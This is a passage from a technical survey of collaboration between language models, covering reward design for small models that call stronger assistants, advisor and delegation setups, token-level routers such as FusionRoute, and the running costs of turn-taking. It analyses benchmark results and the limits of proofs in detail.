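|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | correct, 1.5 (+1.36) | wrong, −1 (−0.91) | wrong, 0 (−0.73) |
| 2% | correct, 0.98 (+0.56) | correct, 0.98 (+1.50) | wrong, 0.02 (−0.24) |
| 0% | wrong, 0 (−0.96) | wrong, −1 (−0.91) | wrong, 0 (−0.73) |
| 10% | wrong, 0 (−0.96) | wrong, 0 (+0.31) | wrong, 0.10 (+1.70) |

If one attempt succeeds alone, training favours it over the one that used help. Without the bonus, the two attempts would have rewards of 1 and 0.98, and training would adjust their probabilities almost equally. If no attempt succeeds alone, the correct attempt with a call gets the largest increase in probability. Even the failed attempt with a call becomes more likely, because its reward is higher than those of the two that failed without one.

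### Do these rewards encourage waste?

When every attempt fails, the rewards are only 0.02 and 0.10, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes them large. The failed attempt with the longest call gets +1.70, more than the +1.36 for solving the problem alone in the first group. The reward also rises with the assistant's share, up to a maximum of 1 if the assistant writes everything. This creates an incentive to waste tokens on questions that neither model can solve.

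Huang and colleagues limit the problem by training only on questions that Qwen3-8B solves in at least five of ten attempts, so a longer call has a good chance of leading to a correct answer. Once a longer call leads to a correct answer, the rewards start to favour shorter calls. The researchers also tested each part of the method by removing it, with Qwen3-1.7B as the controller. The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks.

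| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens from assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.52 | 1.07 |
| Without selecting questions | 48.76 | 3.30 |
| Without the bonus for succeeding alone | 49.34 | 4.10 |
| Without paying for calls when all fail | 47.56 | 0.65 |
| Correctness minus $\rho$, whatever the group's result | 49.30 | 0.43 |

Hard questions do seem to encourage waste. Calls remained rare with the selection, but without it the assistant's share tripled and accuracy fell slightly. Huang and colleagues conclude that rewarding failed calls is necessary, because accuracy fell by two points when they stopped doing so. The simpler reward in the last row casts doubt on this. It gives nothing for failed calls, yet it came within 0.22 points of the full method and used less than half as many of the assistant's tokens. Rewarding failed calls may be needed mainly to offset other parts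 of the same scheme, such as the bonus.

The bonus can also discourage useful calls. Suppose the controller gets a question right 60% of the time alone and 90% of the time with a short call. As long as some attempt in the group succeeds alone, the average reward is about 0.90 for working alone (0.6 × 1.5) and 0.88 for calling (0.9 × 0.98). Training would slightly favour working alone, even though it is 30 percentage points less accurate. In the experiment, however, the bonus cut the assistant's share by about three-quarters with no visible loss of accuracy.

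One lucky success is enough to trigger the bonus. If the controller solves a question 10% of the time and makes four attempts without a call, at least one succeeds in about a third of groups. *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains a model to use a translation tool, avoids this by penalising calls only after several attempts have succeeded without the tool.

Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PyroDash*, object that measuring cost by the share of tokens leaves out the cost of sending the assistant a growing prefix at every call. Their controller, Qwen3.5-4B, can hand over only once, after which the assistant finishes the answer, and the reward subtracts the cost relative to using the assistant alone. With a strong cost penalty, the controller handed over about one question in 80. Its average accuracy still rose from 46.3% to 54.6% during reinforcement learning, so most of the gain presumably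 came from the training. This raises the question of how much of RelayLLM's improvement comes from the assistant.

### What the assistant adds

The table shows average accuracy on the same six benchmarks, which range from grade-school problems to AIME. CITER is the token-level router that learns from correct tokens and correct answers.

| System | Qwen3-0.6B (%) | Qwen3-1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 27.17 | 42.50 |
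| Reinforcement learning alone | 29.91 | 44.06 |
| CITER | 30.77 | 46.81 |
| RelayLLM | 33.04 | 49.52 |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 54.12 | 54.12 |

With Qwen3-1.7B, RelayLLM closed 60% of the gap to the 8-billion-parameter model, which wrote 1.07% of the tokens. RelayLLM gained 5.5 points over reinforcement learning alone, which is the fairer baseline. That baseline trained on all the questions, while RelayLLM trained on selected ones, but this can't explain much of the difference, since RelayLLM still scored 48.76% without the selection.

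Huang and colleagues also blocked the trained controller from using the command, so it had to work alone. Accuracy fell from 66.78% to 60.26% on the four easier benchmarks and from 15.00% to 11.93% on the two AIME contests. Its average over all six was 44.2%, almost the same as with reinforcement learning alone. So the controller had learned little extra mathematics from working with the assistant, and its advantage depended on being able to call the assistant.

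Some of that advantage may not come from the assistant's greater ability. When Huang and colleagues replaced the assistant with Qwen3-0.6B, which is weaker than the controller, the pair still did better than the controller with calls blocked. A controller trained to make calls probably performs worse when it can't, regardless of how much the assistant would have helped. The controller also seems to adapt to the assistant it was trained with, since a 14-billion-parameter assistant did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter one used in training.

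Choosing the length of each call mainly saves tokens. A controller that always requested 20 tokens scored 49.41% with 1.32% of tokens from the assistant, nearly the same as the full method. One that always requested 500 scored 51.17%, with 5.37% of tokens from the assistant.

RelayLLM's reward would count one answer printed in the paper as a success even though its reasoning is wrong. The problem describes a list of positive integers that add up to 30. The list's only mode is 9, and its median is an integer that isn't in the list. The task is to add up the squares of the integers. The controller requests 300 tokens from the assistant, which tries several lists and makes mistakes. The controller then settles on 9, 9, 1, 3 and 8, and correctly adds up the squares to get 236. But the median of that list is 8, which is in the list. The correct list is 5, 7, 9 and 9, whose squares also happen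 to add up to 236.

To separate useful calls from unnecessary ones, *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains a second network to estimate when the model can manage without help. It then uses these estimates to judge each part of an answer separately. On questions it could answer from memory, the 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than a version trained on a single reward and used tools 53% less often.

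RelayLLM trained only on mathematics, but the benefit carried over to other subjects:

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B alone (%) | Reinforcement learning alone (%) | CITER (%) | RelayLLM (%) | Qwen3-8B alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 46.90 | 49.76 | 53.38 | 59.03 | 66.46 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 24.46 | 26.01 | 28.25 | 29.93 | 36.21 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 9.91 | 10.89 | 11.67 | 12.46 | 15.31 |

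Huang and colleagues conclude that the controller recognises gaps in its knowledge. The scores fit that explanation, but the comparison doesn't include how much of the text the assistant wrote on these tests. A controller could produce the same gains by calling the assistant more often on unfamiliar questions, or by letting it write more of each answer.

### Sending a question

Requesting the next $n$ tokens doesn't tell the assistant what is missing. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the controller instead writes a question, chooses one of three stronger models to answer it, and continues its own reasoning with the reply. The stronger model sees only the question, not the original problem, and the program rejects questions that copy too much of the problem, so the controller has to work out what it needs.

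An experiment by Lee and colleagues motivated this design. They stopped models partway through wrong answers, at points from which no sampled continuation reached the right answer. Adding a phrase such as "Wait, let me double-check" helped only a little. Adding relevant information helped much more, although smaller models made less use of it than larger ones. More reasoning helps mainly when a model can already reach the solution.

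Their reward takes a different approach to failure:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda C & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the cost relative to other attempts at the same problem, and $\lambda$ is its weight. A failed call receives no reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages calls on hopeless problems. To make sure the controller tries calling at all, the researchers first train it on failed solutions that one question to the other model can fix.

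The 4-billion-parameter controller solved 46.0% of 1,158 hard problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 21.2% for the untrained Qwen3-4B and 41.6% for Qwen3-14B. But a single attempt succeeded only 16.9% of the time.

### Consulting a stronger model

Commercial systems have one model call another for longer pieces of work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a working model can consult an advisor model, typically a stronger one. This reverses the arrangement in Asawa and colleagues' experiments, where a small trained model advised a large one.

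According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the working model calls the advisor by writing a command with no content, so it decides only when to call. Anthropic's server then sends the advisor the whole conversation, including the results of other tools. The advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens, is added to the working model's prefix, and the working model continues writing. As with the trained advisors, this isn't turn-taking in the strict sense. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* says that the advisor must rank at least as high as the working model, and that an Opus model can advise another Opus model.

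The working model, rather than a fixed rule, decides when to call the advisor. Anthropic influences this decision with written instructions, such as to consult the advisor before starting serious work, when errors keep recurring, and before declaring the task complete. The effect of these instructions varies by model and task. Reminding models that hadn't yet called the advisor raised the success rate of Haiku, Anthropic's small model, by about 7 points, but had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly worsened Opus's performance.

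In Anthropic's tests on programming tasks, Haiku scored about 7.5 points higher when a stricter instruction required it to consult the advisor before changing any file. The same instruction lowered scores on a web-research benchmark by about 4 points. For tasks where the first call normally came at the seventh step or later, a reminder at the second step was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, presumably because the advisor had too little information at that stage.

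Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. With an advisor, Sonnet 4.6 gained only 2.7 points on a programming benchmark, and its cost per task fell by 11.9%. That saving is hard to attribute to the advisor, because Sonnet reasoned at length before answering only when it worked alone. For newer models, The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Sonnet 5 advised by Fable 5 reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance on SWE-bench Pro, another programming test. Sonnet consulted Fable roughly once per task.

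### Delegating whole subtasks

A strong model can also make the calls and leave the easier work to a weak one. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) describes such a system, built on top of Claude Code. The frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol, leads the task and writes short briefs, for example to find the code behind a bug or run the tests. A small model carries out each brief with its own tools and prefix. Only the small model's final report enters the frontier model's prefix, so the frontier model does not have to process the files and test output that the small model read.

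Gu and Lin trained nothing for this. They wrote an instruction telling the frontier model to delegate investigation and testing, to make the code changes itself, and to check any fact on which a change depends. The systems therefore differ in how much they learn and how much their designers write by hand:

| System | How it decides when to call | Designed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Learns from calls that make text easier to predict | Limit of one call, looser rule for starting it |
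| RelayLLM | Learns timing and length from rewards | Rewards and choice of training questions |
| Advisor tool | Working model decides, following instructions | Guidance on timing and on how to treat advice |
| Delegent | Frontier model decides, following instructions | Guidance on what to delegate, choice of small model |

On 50 long programming tasks from DeepSWE, Delegent used Qwen3.8-27B as the small model and cut spending on the frontier model by 67%, while the number of tasks solved stayed at 29. The saving falls to 62% when the small model's cost is included at commercial prices. The median task took 38 minutes instead of 25. A test of only 50 tasks could miss a modest loss in performance. The evidence is stronger across all three programming benchmarks, where GPT-6.1-Sol solved 138 of 175 tasks both alone and with the small model.

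The written instruction accounts for much of the saving. Even without Delegent, Claude Code starts helpers for parts of a task, but they normally run on the frontier model too. Gu and Lin varied the instruction and the helper separately on DeepSWE:

| Helper | Solved without instruction | Frontier cost | Solved with instruction | Frontier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol itself | 29 | 100% | 34 | 60% |
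| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 55% | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 | 51% | 30 | 34% |

The instruction alone saved 40%, and switching to a small helper saved a further 27 percentage points. The instruction also seems to have protected the system from a weak helper. MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, solved none of 30 DeepSWE tasks alone, yet with the instruction it was as useful as the much larger Qwen model. The best result, 34 tasks, came from GPT-6.1-Sol with copies of itself as helpers. The difference of four or five tasks may be chance, but the small helpers appear to cause no loss only when compared with the frontier model without the instruction.

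The saving also depends on how the frontier model works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it edits and takes far fewer steps, so there is less work to hand over, and its cost fell by only 31%.

Delegation can also increase costs. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a strong model had a cheap local model write code, then inspected the result. In all five categories of structured task, the strong model cost less per verified success when it did the work itself. In a further set of tasks, one delegation arrangement cost about 8.6 times as much as working directly. The strong model used more tokens specifying, reviewing and repairing the delegated work than it saved by delegating. Delegent avoids much of this expense because its frontier model writes the code itself and delegates work that it can check more cheaply.

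## When several models can do better than the best of them

A group of models can beat its best member only if the others get some things right that the best one gets wrong. Researchers call this property complementarity. Without it, delegating work to a cheaper model can still save money, but the result can't be better than the best model's own.

Suppose that two models answer the same 100 questions. The stronger one gets 70 right and the weaker one 60.

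| | Weaker model right | Weaker model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model right | 50 | 20 |
| Stronger model wrong | 10 | 20 |

A program that always picked the right model would score 80. Its gain over the stronger model comes entirely from the 10 questions that only the weaker model gets right. If exactly one model is right on a share $d$ of the questions, and the models' accuracies differ by $g$, the largest possible gain is

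$$\frac{d - g}{2}$$

Here that is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points. Combining two models can therefore help most when they are about equally good but fail on different questions.

Real programs achieve only part of this gain because they have to predict which model is right. Suppose a program gives 15 questions to the weaker model. If only the weaker model is right on 8 of them and only the stronger one is right on 5, the program gains 3 points over using the stronger model alone.

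Luck can make models look more complementary than they are. Two models that guess at random on four-option questions would each score 25%, but a program that picked the correct answer whenever either model gave it would score 44%. The limit of 80 applies only to programs that choose between complete answers. Models that take turns writing one answer can solve problems that each fails alone, as Llama-7B and Llemma-34B did when evaluating $a^3 \cdot a^2$.

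### An early case with classifiers

*Predicting on the Edge* (Narayan, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a small and a large model together could beat the large one alone with a simple rule. The small model processes every example and passes those where it is most uncertain to the large model. The experiments used Google's T5 models, with 60 million parameters in the small one and up to 3 billion in the larger ones. The six tasks included sorting reviews, detecting toxic comments and translating from English to German.

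In translation, the larger model alone scored 24 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. When it handled only the 35% of sentences that the small model was least sure about, the pair scored 25. On the other tasks, the pair beat the 3-billion-parameter model by at most 0.5% with this kind of rule. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because they use the handover rate that worked best on the test data.

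The pair can do better than the larger model alone because larger models are sometimes worse on examples where the small model's confidence is very high. Narayan and colleagues suggest that a larger model may fit mislabelled training examples that a small one does not. They also cite a comparison in which the language model BERT-Large did better than the smaller BERT-Base on 7% of examples and worse on 4.5%. Always choosing the better model for each example would therefore have added 4.5 points to BERT-Large's score.

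Gains were larger when the two models were close in accuracy and disagreed often, as the formula predicts. On the task of sorting questions by topic, for example, the gain was 2.1% when the larger model had 220 million parameters and 0.5% when it had 3 billion.

### Adding up the loss from each token

Choosing a model for each token gives many more chances both to use complementary skills and to make mistakes. Xiong and colleagues analyse this in their work on FusionRoute, whose router adds its own logits to those of a selected specialist. They compare FusionRoute with an ideal system that always chooses the best possible next token.

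Let $V^*(x_{<t})$ be the reward that the ideal writer would expect from continuing a given prefix. Let $Q^*(x_{<t}, x_t)$ be the reward to expect if the system writes token $x_t$ and the ideal writer does the rest. The difference between them is the token's shortfall. The argument then has three premises:

1. The system's total loss is the sum of the shortfalls of the tokens it writes.
2. After every possible prefix, at least one specialist would write a token with an expected shortfall of at most $\Delta$.
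3. The router always selects such a specialist.

The first premise is a theorem from reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

$$V^*(\text{prompt}) - V(\text{prompt}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[ V^*(x_{<t}) - Q^*(x_{<t}, x_t) \right]$$

where $V$ is the reward that the system itself can expect, and the average is over the answers it writes.

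To see why, suppose a four-token answer receives a mark between 0 and 1 at the end. The ideal writer's expected mark is 0.9 at the start. It is still 0.9 after the system's first token, 0.7 after the second and third, and 0.6 after the fourth. The second token's shortfall is 0.2 and the fourth's is 0.1, which add up to the total loss of 0.3. R2R's guarantee uses similar reasoning, with the large model in place of the ideal writer.

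If all three premises hold, the total loss is at most $T\Delta$. This limit can be too loose to be useful. With 1,000 tokens and a shortfall of up to 0.001 each, the loss could be as large as 1. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, even a system that always fails satisfies that limit. To guarantee a loss of at most one percentage point, the shortfall would have to be at most 0.00001 per token.

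In Xiong and colleagues' setup, each token can earn a reward of up to 1, so a 1,000-token answer can earn up to 1,000 and a loss of 1 would be negligible. But their experiments mostly score the finished answer as right or wrong, and a loss of 1 is then the difference between the two. Most tokens probably have almost no shortfall, so the lemma itself implies a smaller loss than the limit does. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens can affect the result, the same $\Delta$ gives a maximum loss of 0.05.

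### When no specialist can continue well

The second premise is strong because it covers every prefix, including those with mistakes. A more realistic premise would require a good specialist only after good prefixes, such as those in the training data. Xiong and colleagues prove that this weaker premise isn't enough, even if some sequence of specialists would produce a nearly perfect answer.

A simplified version of their proof has two specialists write a 20-token answer, with each token earning up to one point. Both specialists always earn nearly full marks for the first ten tokens. Either specialist can write each of these tokens, so there are 1,024 possible sequences of writers, and only one leads to a text that the specialists can continue well. After any other sequence, almost everything they write earns nothing, although the ideal writer could still earn full marks.

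The router in the proof is given only how well the ideal writer would do after each token. Those values are the same for all 1,024 orders until it is too late, so the router can only guess, and it will almost always lose about 9 of the 20 points.

*FutureBridge* raises a similar concern about tokens that lead to a good answer only if a strong model writes what follows. The proof shows that such traps can exist, but not how common they are. It also doesn't cover routers that learn from other information. Switch Generation, for example, tries each candidate and lets the available models finish the answer, which would reveal some of these traps.

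FusionRoute addresses this by adding the router's logits to the specialist's, so the combined prediction can favour a token that no specialist would have chosen. The new guarantee requires the combined prediction to be close to the ideal writer's, instead of requiring a good specialist after every prefix.

However, that limit on the loss also grows with the length of the answer. It gives little reason to use several models, because a single model whose predictions were equally close to the ideal writer's would have the same guarantee. Xiong and colleagues reply that learning to correct a good specialist should be easier than learning to write the whole answer. That is plausible, but only an experiment can show whether it is true.

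### How much comes from the router itself?

The router starts as a copy of the instruction-following specialist, so it is a capable language model before its training as a router begins. It first trains on 200,000 examples of mathematics, programming and general instructions, learning both to write answers and to choose specialists. It then trains on a mixture of 100,000 such examples and 100,000 pairs of answers in which one answer is better than the other.

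In this second stage, the router learns to make the combined system prefer the better answer. Let $a$ be the router's own preference for the better answer and $b$ the selected specialists' preference, both measured on a logarithmic scale. The loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a+b)}}$$

Only the router is trained, so $b$ acts as a fixed starting point. Suppose $a$ is 0. If the specialists strongly favour the better answer, with $b = 3$, the gradient on $a$ has a size of 0.05. If they favour the worse answer equally strongly, with $b = -3$, it is 0.95. The router therefore learns most where the specialists are wrong. The layer that selects specialists isn't trained on the preference pairs, because that tends to make its choices worse.

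Xiong and colleagues tested three specialists from the Llama 3 family, with 8 billion parameters each, and three from Gemma 2, with 2 billion each. The scores are averages over two mathematics tests, two programming tests and one instruction-following test. The last row follows from their results for the individual specialists.

| System | Llama 3 (%) | Gemma 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 51.2 | 39.8 |
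| Three full answers, with a reward model picking one | 46.6 | 40.8 |
| Specialists chosen token by token, without the router's logits | 52.2 | 38.4 |
| Router's model, trained to answer alone | 53.6 | 39.4 |
| FusionRoute | 56.6 | 42.6 |
| Best specialist for each test | 58.2 | 44.6 |

Choosing between specialists contributed little by itself. It scored one point higher than the best specialist with Llama 3 and more than a point lower with Gemma 2. In both families, the router's model did better when it answered alone than when it only chose which specialist would write.

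Even so, FusionRoute scored 3 points higher than that model alone in both families. Each lead is about two standard errors, so the combination probably does help. But FusionRoute runs two models for every token, and Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether adding the router's logits to those of the same specialist every time would work as well. The benefit could come more from blending two competent models than from choosing the right specialist.

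The strongest reason for caution is in the last row, where FusionRoute beat the best specialist on only one of the ten tests across the two families, tied on two and did worse on seven. On nine of the ten tests, the best specialist was the one trained for that subject, so a query router that could recognise mathematics, code and instructions would probably have done at least as well as FusionRoute.

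*KALAVAI* (2026) turns copies of the same model into specialists by training them separately. With models of 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, a trained router reached the same average loss as always using the best specialist for each subject. The router still switched specialists 2.2 times per prompt when a prompt mixed subjects, so it wasn't choosing just one per text. These results measure how well the system predicts text, and the pattern might be different for correct answers.

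Token-level routers also need to beat random switching, which, as Fu and colleagues point out, requires no training. The FusionRoute results don't include that comparison.

### A comparison of 26 methods

Most papers compare a new method with only a few others. Feng and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *MoCo*, a library of collaboration methods they released in January 2026 and revised in October. They tested two pools of three models each. The first contained models specialised through training on different data, and the second the general-purpose models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The tests covered question answering, mathematics, reasoning, safety, programming and following instructions.

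Feng and colleagues report that collaboration beat the best single model in 61.0% of settings. Counting the scores in their main table gives 56% overall, with 50% for the specialised pool and 66% for the general-purpose one. Both figures include improvements of any size. In question answering, a trained query router counts as a success because it scored 0.589 against the best single model's 0.588.

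The table shows the average scores of selected methods. The last two methods combine weights, which isn't possible with the general-purpose pool.

| Method | What the models share | Specialised pool | General-purpose pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | Nothing | 0.549 | 0.582 |
| Switch Generation | Turns of many tokens | 0.493 | 0.625 |
| MentorCollab | Short turns | 0.316 | 0.419 |
| Nudging | Single words | 0.550 | 0.625 |
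| Query router using written descriptions of the models | The question | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| LLM Blender, which ranks and merges answers | Full answers | 0.550 | 0.694 |
| Sparta, which trains models on each other's judgments | Full answers | 0.707 | 0.658 |
| Greedy Soup, which averages weights | Weights | 0.603 | – |
| Model Swarms, which searches for better weights | Weights | 0.729 | – |

With the specialised pool, Switch Generation did worse than the best single model. With the general-purpose pool it did better, but only because of its score for following instructions. On the other five subjects it averaged 0.550, below the best single model's 0.572. A reward model scored how well the systems followed instructions, and Feng and colleagues rescaled those scores so that the worst system got 0 and the best got 1. A method's average therefore depends partly on which other methods it is compared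 with.

Sharing full answers or weights worked better overall. The weight-based methods averaged 0.601, against 0.535 across all methods. But Sparta and Model Swarms also adapt the models to each task, and the main table has no single model with the same amount of extra training, so some of their lead may come from that training rather than from collaboration. In the general-purpose pool, the query router that used only descriptions of the models beat every turn-taking method in the comparison.

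These results are a fair test of the library's default settings, but a weaker test of the methods themselves. Feng and colleagues adapted the main idea of each method and didn't try to reproduce the original experiments. They designed Switch Generation for pretrained and aligned models, but both pools contain only models that already follow instructions. With the specialised pool, MentorCollab solved only 0.9% of programming problems, while the best single model solved 55.3%, which suggests a problem with the setup. All the models in the main comparison have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most answers had a limit of 512 tokens. The main table doesn't include Co-LLM.

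### Did collaboration solve impossible problems?

Feng and colleagues also found that the collaborative systems solved, on average, 18.5% of the problems that none of the three specialised models solved alone. They call this "collaborative emergence" and conclude that new skills appear when models work together.

A simpler explanation is that some of the problems weren't impossible. The models sampled their answers at random with a temperature of 0.7, so a model that fails once may succeed the next time. Suppose that, out of 1,000 problems, 200 are hopeless and each model has a 40% chance of solving each of the other 800. If the attempts are independent, all three models fail on 173 of those 800, so 373 problems look impossible in total. One more attempt by one of the same models would solve 69 of them, or 18.5% of the 373.

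These numbers are invented to match the result, but they show that a rate of 18.5% doesn't require a new skill. For general question answering, the reported rate was 15.8%. Many of those questions have four options, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because models that share a misconception would do worse than guessing on the questions they all got wrong.

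The count also leaves out problems that a single model solved and the collaborative system got wrong. In safety, a form of contrastive decoding solved the highest share of "impossible" problems, at 27.0%. Its average over all subjects was 0.374, far below the best single model's 0.549.

A proper test would give one model as many attempts, or as many tokens, as the collaborative system uses. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) made this kind of comparison for methods in which a model of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters reviews its own answers and tries to improve them. With the same number of tokens, none of the methods beat sampling more answers in any of four settings, and they did significantly worse in six comparisons. These methods use a single model, so the result doesn't directly apply to collaboration.

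Feng and colleagues come closest to such a test in an experiment with pools of eight models. Each pool contained eight copies of one model, four copies each of two models, two copies each of four, or eight different models. Results improved as the number of different models rose, so extra attempts don't seem to explain the whole improvement, although the more varied pools may also have contained stronger models. The claim about new skills remains open because the experiment measured overall performance, not how often the pools solved "impossible" problems.

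### A generalist that overrules a specialist

Two methods from 2026 pair a general model with a specialist, the case in which complementarity seems most likely. The first needs no training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, let a scientific model write by default and a general reasoning model take over when their predictions differ sharply:

1. The specialist drafts ten tokens.
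2. The generalist processes the draft in a single run, which gives its own prediction at each position.
3. The program measures how much the two predictions differ, and keeps the specialist's tokens as long as the difference stays below a threshold.
4. At the first position above the threshold, the generalist writes the token. The program discards the rest of the draft and the specialist starts a new one.

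The procedure resembles speculative decoding but doesn't try to reproduce either model's output. Its measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each prediction with the average of the two:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{m(v)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{m(v)}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.69 for predictions with no tokens in common. If one model gives token A a probability of 0.95 and token B 0.05, and the other model gives the reverse, the divergence is 0.49.

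Wang and colleagues prove that this rule can bring predictions closer to ideal ones, on average, than either model can alone. They assume that the generalist is always fairly close to ideal, and that the specialist is even closer within its field but far off outside it. The square root of the divergence behaves like a distance, so if the generalist is near the ideal prediction and the specialist is far from the generalist, the specialist must also be far from the ideal. A large divergence therefore means that the text is outside the specialist's field.

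The conditions are very strict at the threshold of 0.65 that the researchers used for one of their chemistry benchmarks. If $\tau$ is the threshold, the specialist's distance from the ideal outside its field must exceed $\sqrt{\tau}$ plus the generalist's maximum distance from the ideal. The largest possible distance is $\sqrt{0.69}$, or 0.83, and $\sqrt{0.65}$ is 0.81. So the generalist would have to stay within about 0.03 of the ideal at every position, and a model that good would hardly need a specialist. The conditions are easier to meet at the threshold of about 0.2 used for another benchmark.

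Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this measure can't detect errors that both models share.

In tests on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the generalist was R1-32B, the same model that R2R used. Each subject had a different specialist.

| Subject | Specialist alone (%) | Generalist alone (%) | Divergence Decoding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 15.3 | 23.6 | 37.5 |
| Biology | 34.7 | 52.6 | 63.2 |
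| Physics | 26.7 | 61.6 | 70.9 |

The pair scored highest in every subject, but each subject had few questions. In biology, the scores are consistent with 10 correct answers out of 19 for the generalist and 12 for the pair. In chemistry, both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they probably often failed to give a usable answer. Part of the pair's gain may come from finishing more answers.

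The broader evidence comes from ChemBench, a chemistry test with nine subject areas. Tested with two pairs of models in each area, Divergence Decoding beat both models in the pair in 15 of 18 comparisons, usually by a few points. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance, though the researchers set the threshold separately for each benchmark.

The choice of threshold matters on ChemCoTBench, which tests reasoning about molecules. In a task that involved replacing part of a molecule, the specialist scored 56 alone, while the pair scored 60 at a threshold of 0.64, 66 at 0.65, and 52 at 0.66. A real effect of the threshold is unlikely to change so abruptly, so the sampling must add a lot of noise.

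On this benchmark, the generalist supplied only about 3–5% of the tokens, and most of those were ordinary words rather than chemical terms, so the specialist supplied most of the chemistry. Around 77% of the generalist's interventions came in the first quarter of the reasoning, so it mainly influenced how the reasoning began.

### Combining a fine-tuned model with its original

Fine-tuning a model on one subject often weakens its other abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *CPR for LLMs* (Ki, Nam and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model and uses the fine-tuned one only where it helps. CPR stands for critical-point routing, and a critical point is a token of a correct answer that the fine-tuned model predicts and the original model does not. Unlike R2R's critical tokens, these tokens need not change the course of the answer.

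The original model runs at every position. One small network summarises the question from its hidden states, and another uses that summary and the current hidden state to estimate the probability $p_t$ that the fine-tuned model is needed. The program smooths these estimates so that the choice doesn't flip back and forth:

$$m_t = 0.5\, m_{t-1} + 0.5\, p_t$$

If $m_t$ is below 0.35, the original model writes the token. If it is above 0.65, the fine-tuned model does. In between, the program takes a weighted average of the two models' predictions, giving the fine-tuned model the weight $m_t$. For example, if the estimates are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the smoothed values are 0.05, 0.48 and 0.69. The original model writes the first token, the second comes from the weighted average, and the fine-tuned model writes the third.

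The table shows results after fine-tuning on grade-school maths problems. "General" is an average over three tests of academic knowledge, common sense and science.

| System | Gemma-3-4B, maths (%) | Gemma-3-4B, general (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, maths (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, general (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8 | 59.2 | 38.3 | 63.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 53.3 | 52.5 | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| Equal average of their predictions | 55.8 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
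| CPR without blending | 53.0 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 63.3 |
| CPR | 56.1 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 62.8 |

CPR beat the fine-tuned model at maths and kept nearly all of the original model's general ability, or even improved on it. Its advantage at maths depended on averaging the models' predictions at uncertain positions. Without averaging, it did slightly worse at maths than the fine-tuned model with Gemma, and clearly worse with Llama. Averaging at every position was almost as good for maths. The router mainly helped to protect general ability, by leaving most tokens to the original model.

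CPR did better than a program that always picks the right model for the subject, using the fine-tuned model for maths and the original for everything else. With maths and general ability weighted equally, that program would average 56.3% with Gemma and 59.1% with Llama, while CPR averaged 58.7% and 61.6%. Without blending, CPR averaged 57.2% and 57.1%, which is better than the program with Gemma but worse with Llama. When Ki and colleagues fine-tuned the models on medical questions, CPR was also about 2 points better than such a program.

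The advantage disappeared with stronger specialists. Ki and colleagues also paired Llama-3.1-8B with OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a publicly available model that had received much more mathematical training. On its own, that model scored 85.4% on the maths tests, but as part of CPR it scored 73.0%. Choosing a model by subject would have averaged 74.4%, compared with 68.6% for CPR. The advantage also disappeared with a small Qwen maths model and with a Gemma model fine-tuned on finance.

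This is likely because CPR leaves most tokens to the original model and blends others, which hurts when the specialist is far better at the task. CPR is therefore most useful when neither model is clearly better within a subject. When one is, a query router that recognises the subject would give better answers and run only one model to write them.

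## What turn-taking costs to run

Turn-taking keeps two models running for every answer, and each has to process what the other writes. So a deferral rate of 5% doesn't cut the cost of running the large model to 5% of what it would be alone.

### Two caches and the switches between them

When a model processes a token, each of its layers produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model reuses at every later token. A program stores them in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole prefix again. Keys and values depend on the model's parameters, so models normally can't share a cache. Before Meditron can write "n" in the Opdualag sentence, it has to process "Opdualag contains" itself, and Llama later has to process "nivolumab".

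If a small controller and a large assistant write a 1,000-token answer and the assistant writes 50 of the tokens, the deferral rate is 5%. The rate is the same whether the assistant writes the tenth token of every twenty or 50 tokens in a row in the middle of the answer.

| | 50 turns of one token | One turn of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Switches between models | 100 | 2 |
| Answer tokens the assistant reads | 940 | 475 |
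| The same, if it keeps no cache between turns | 24,950 | 475 |
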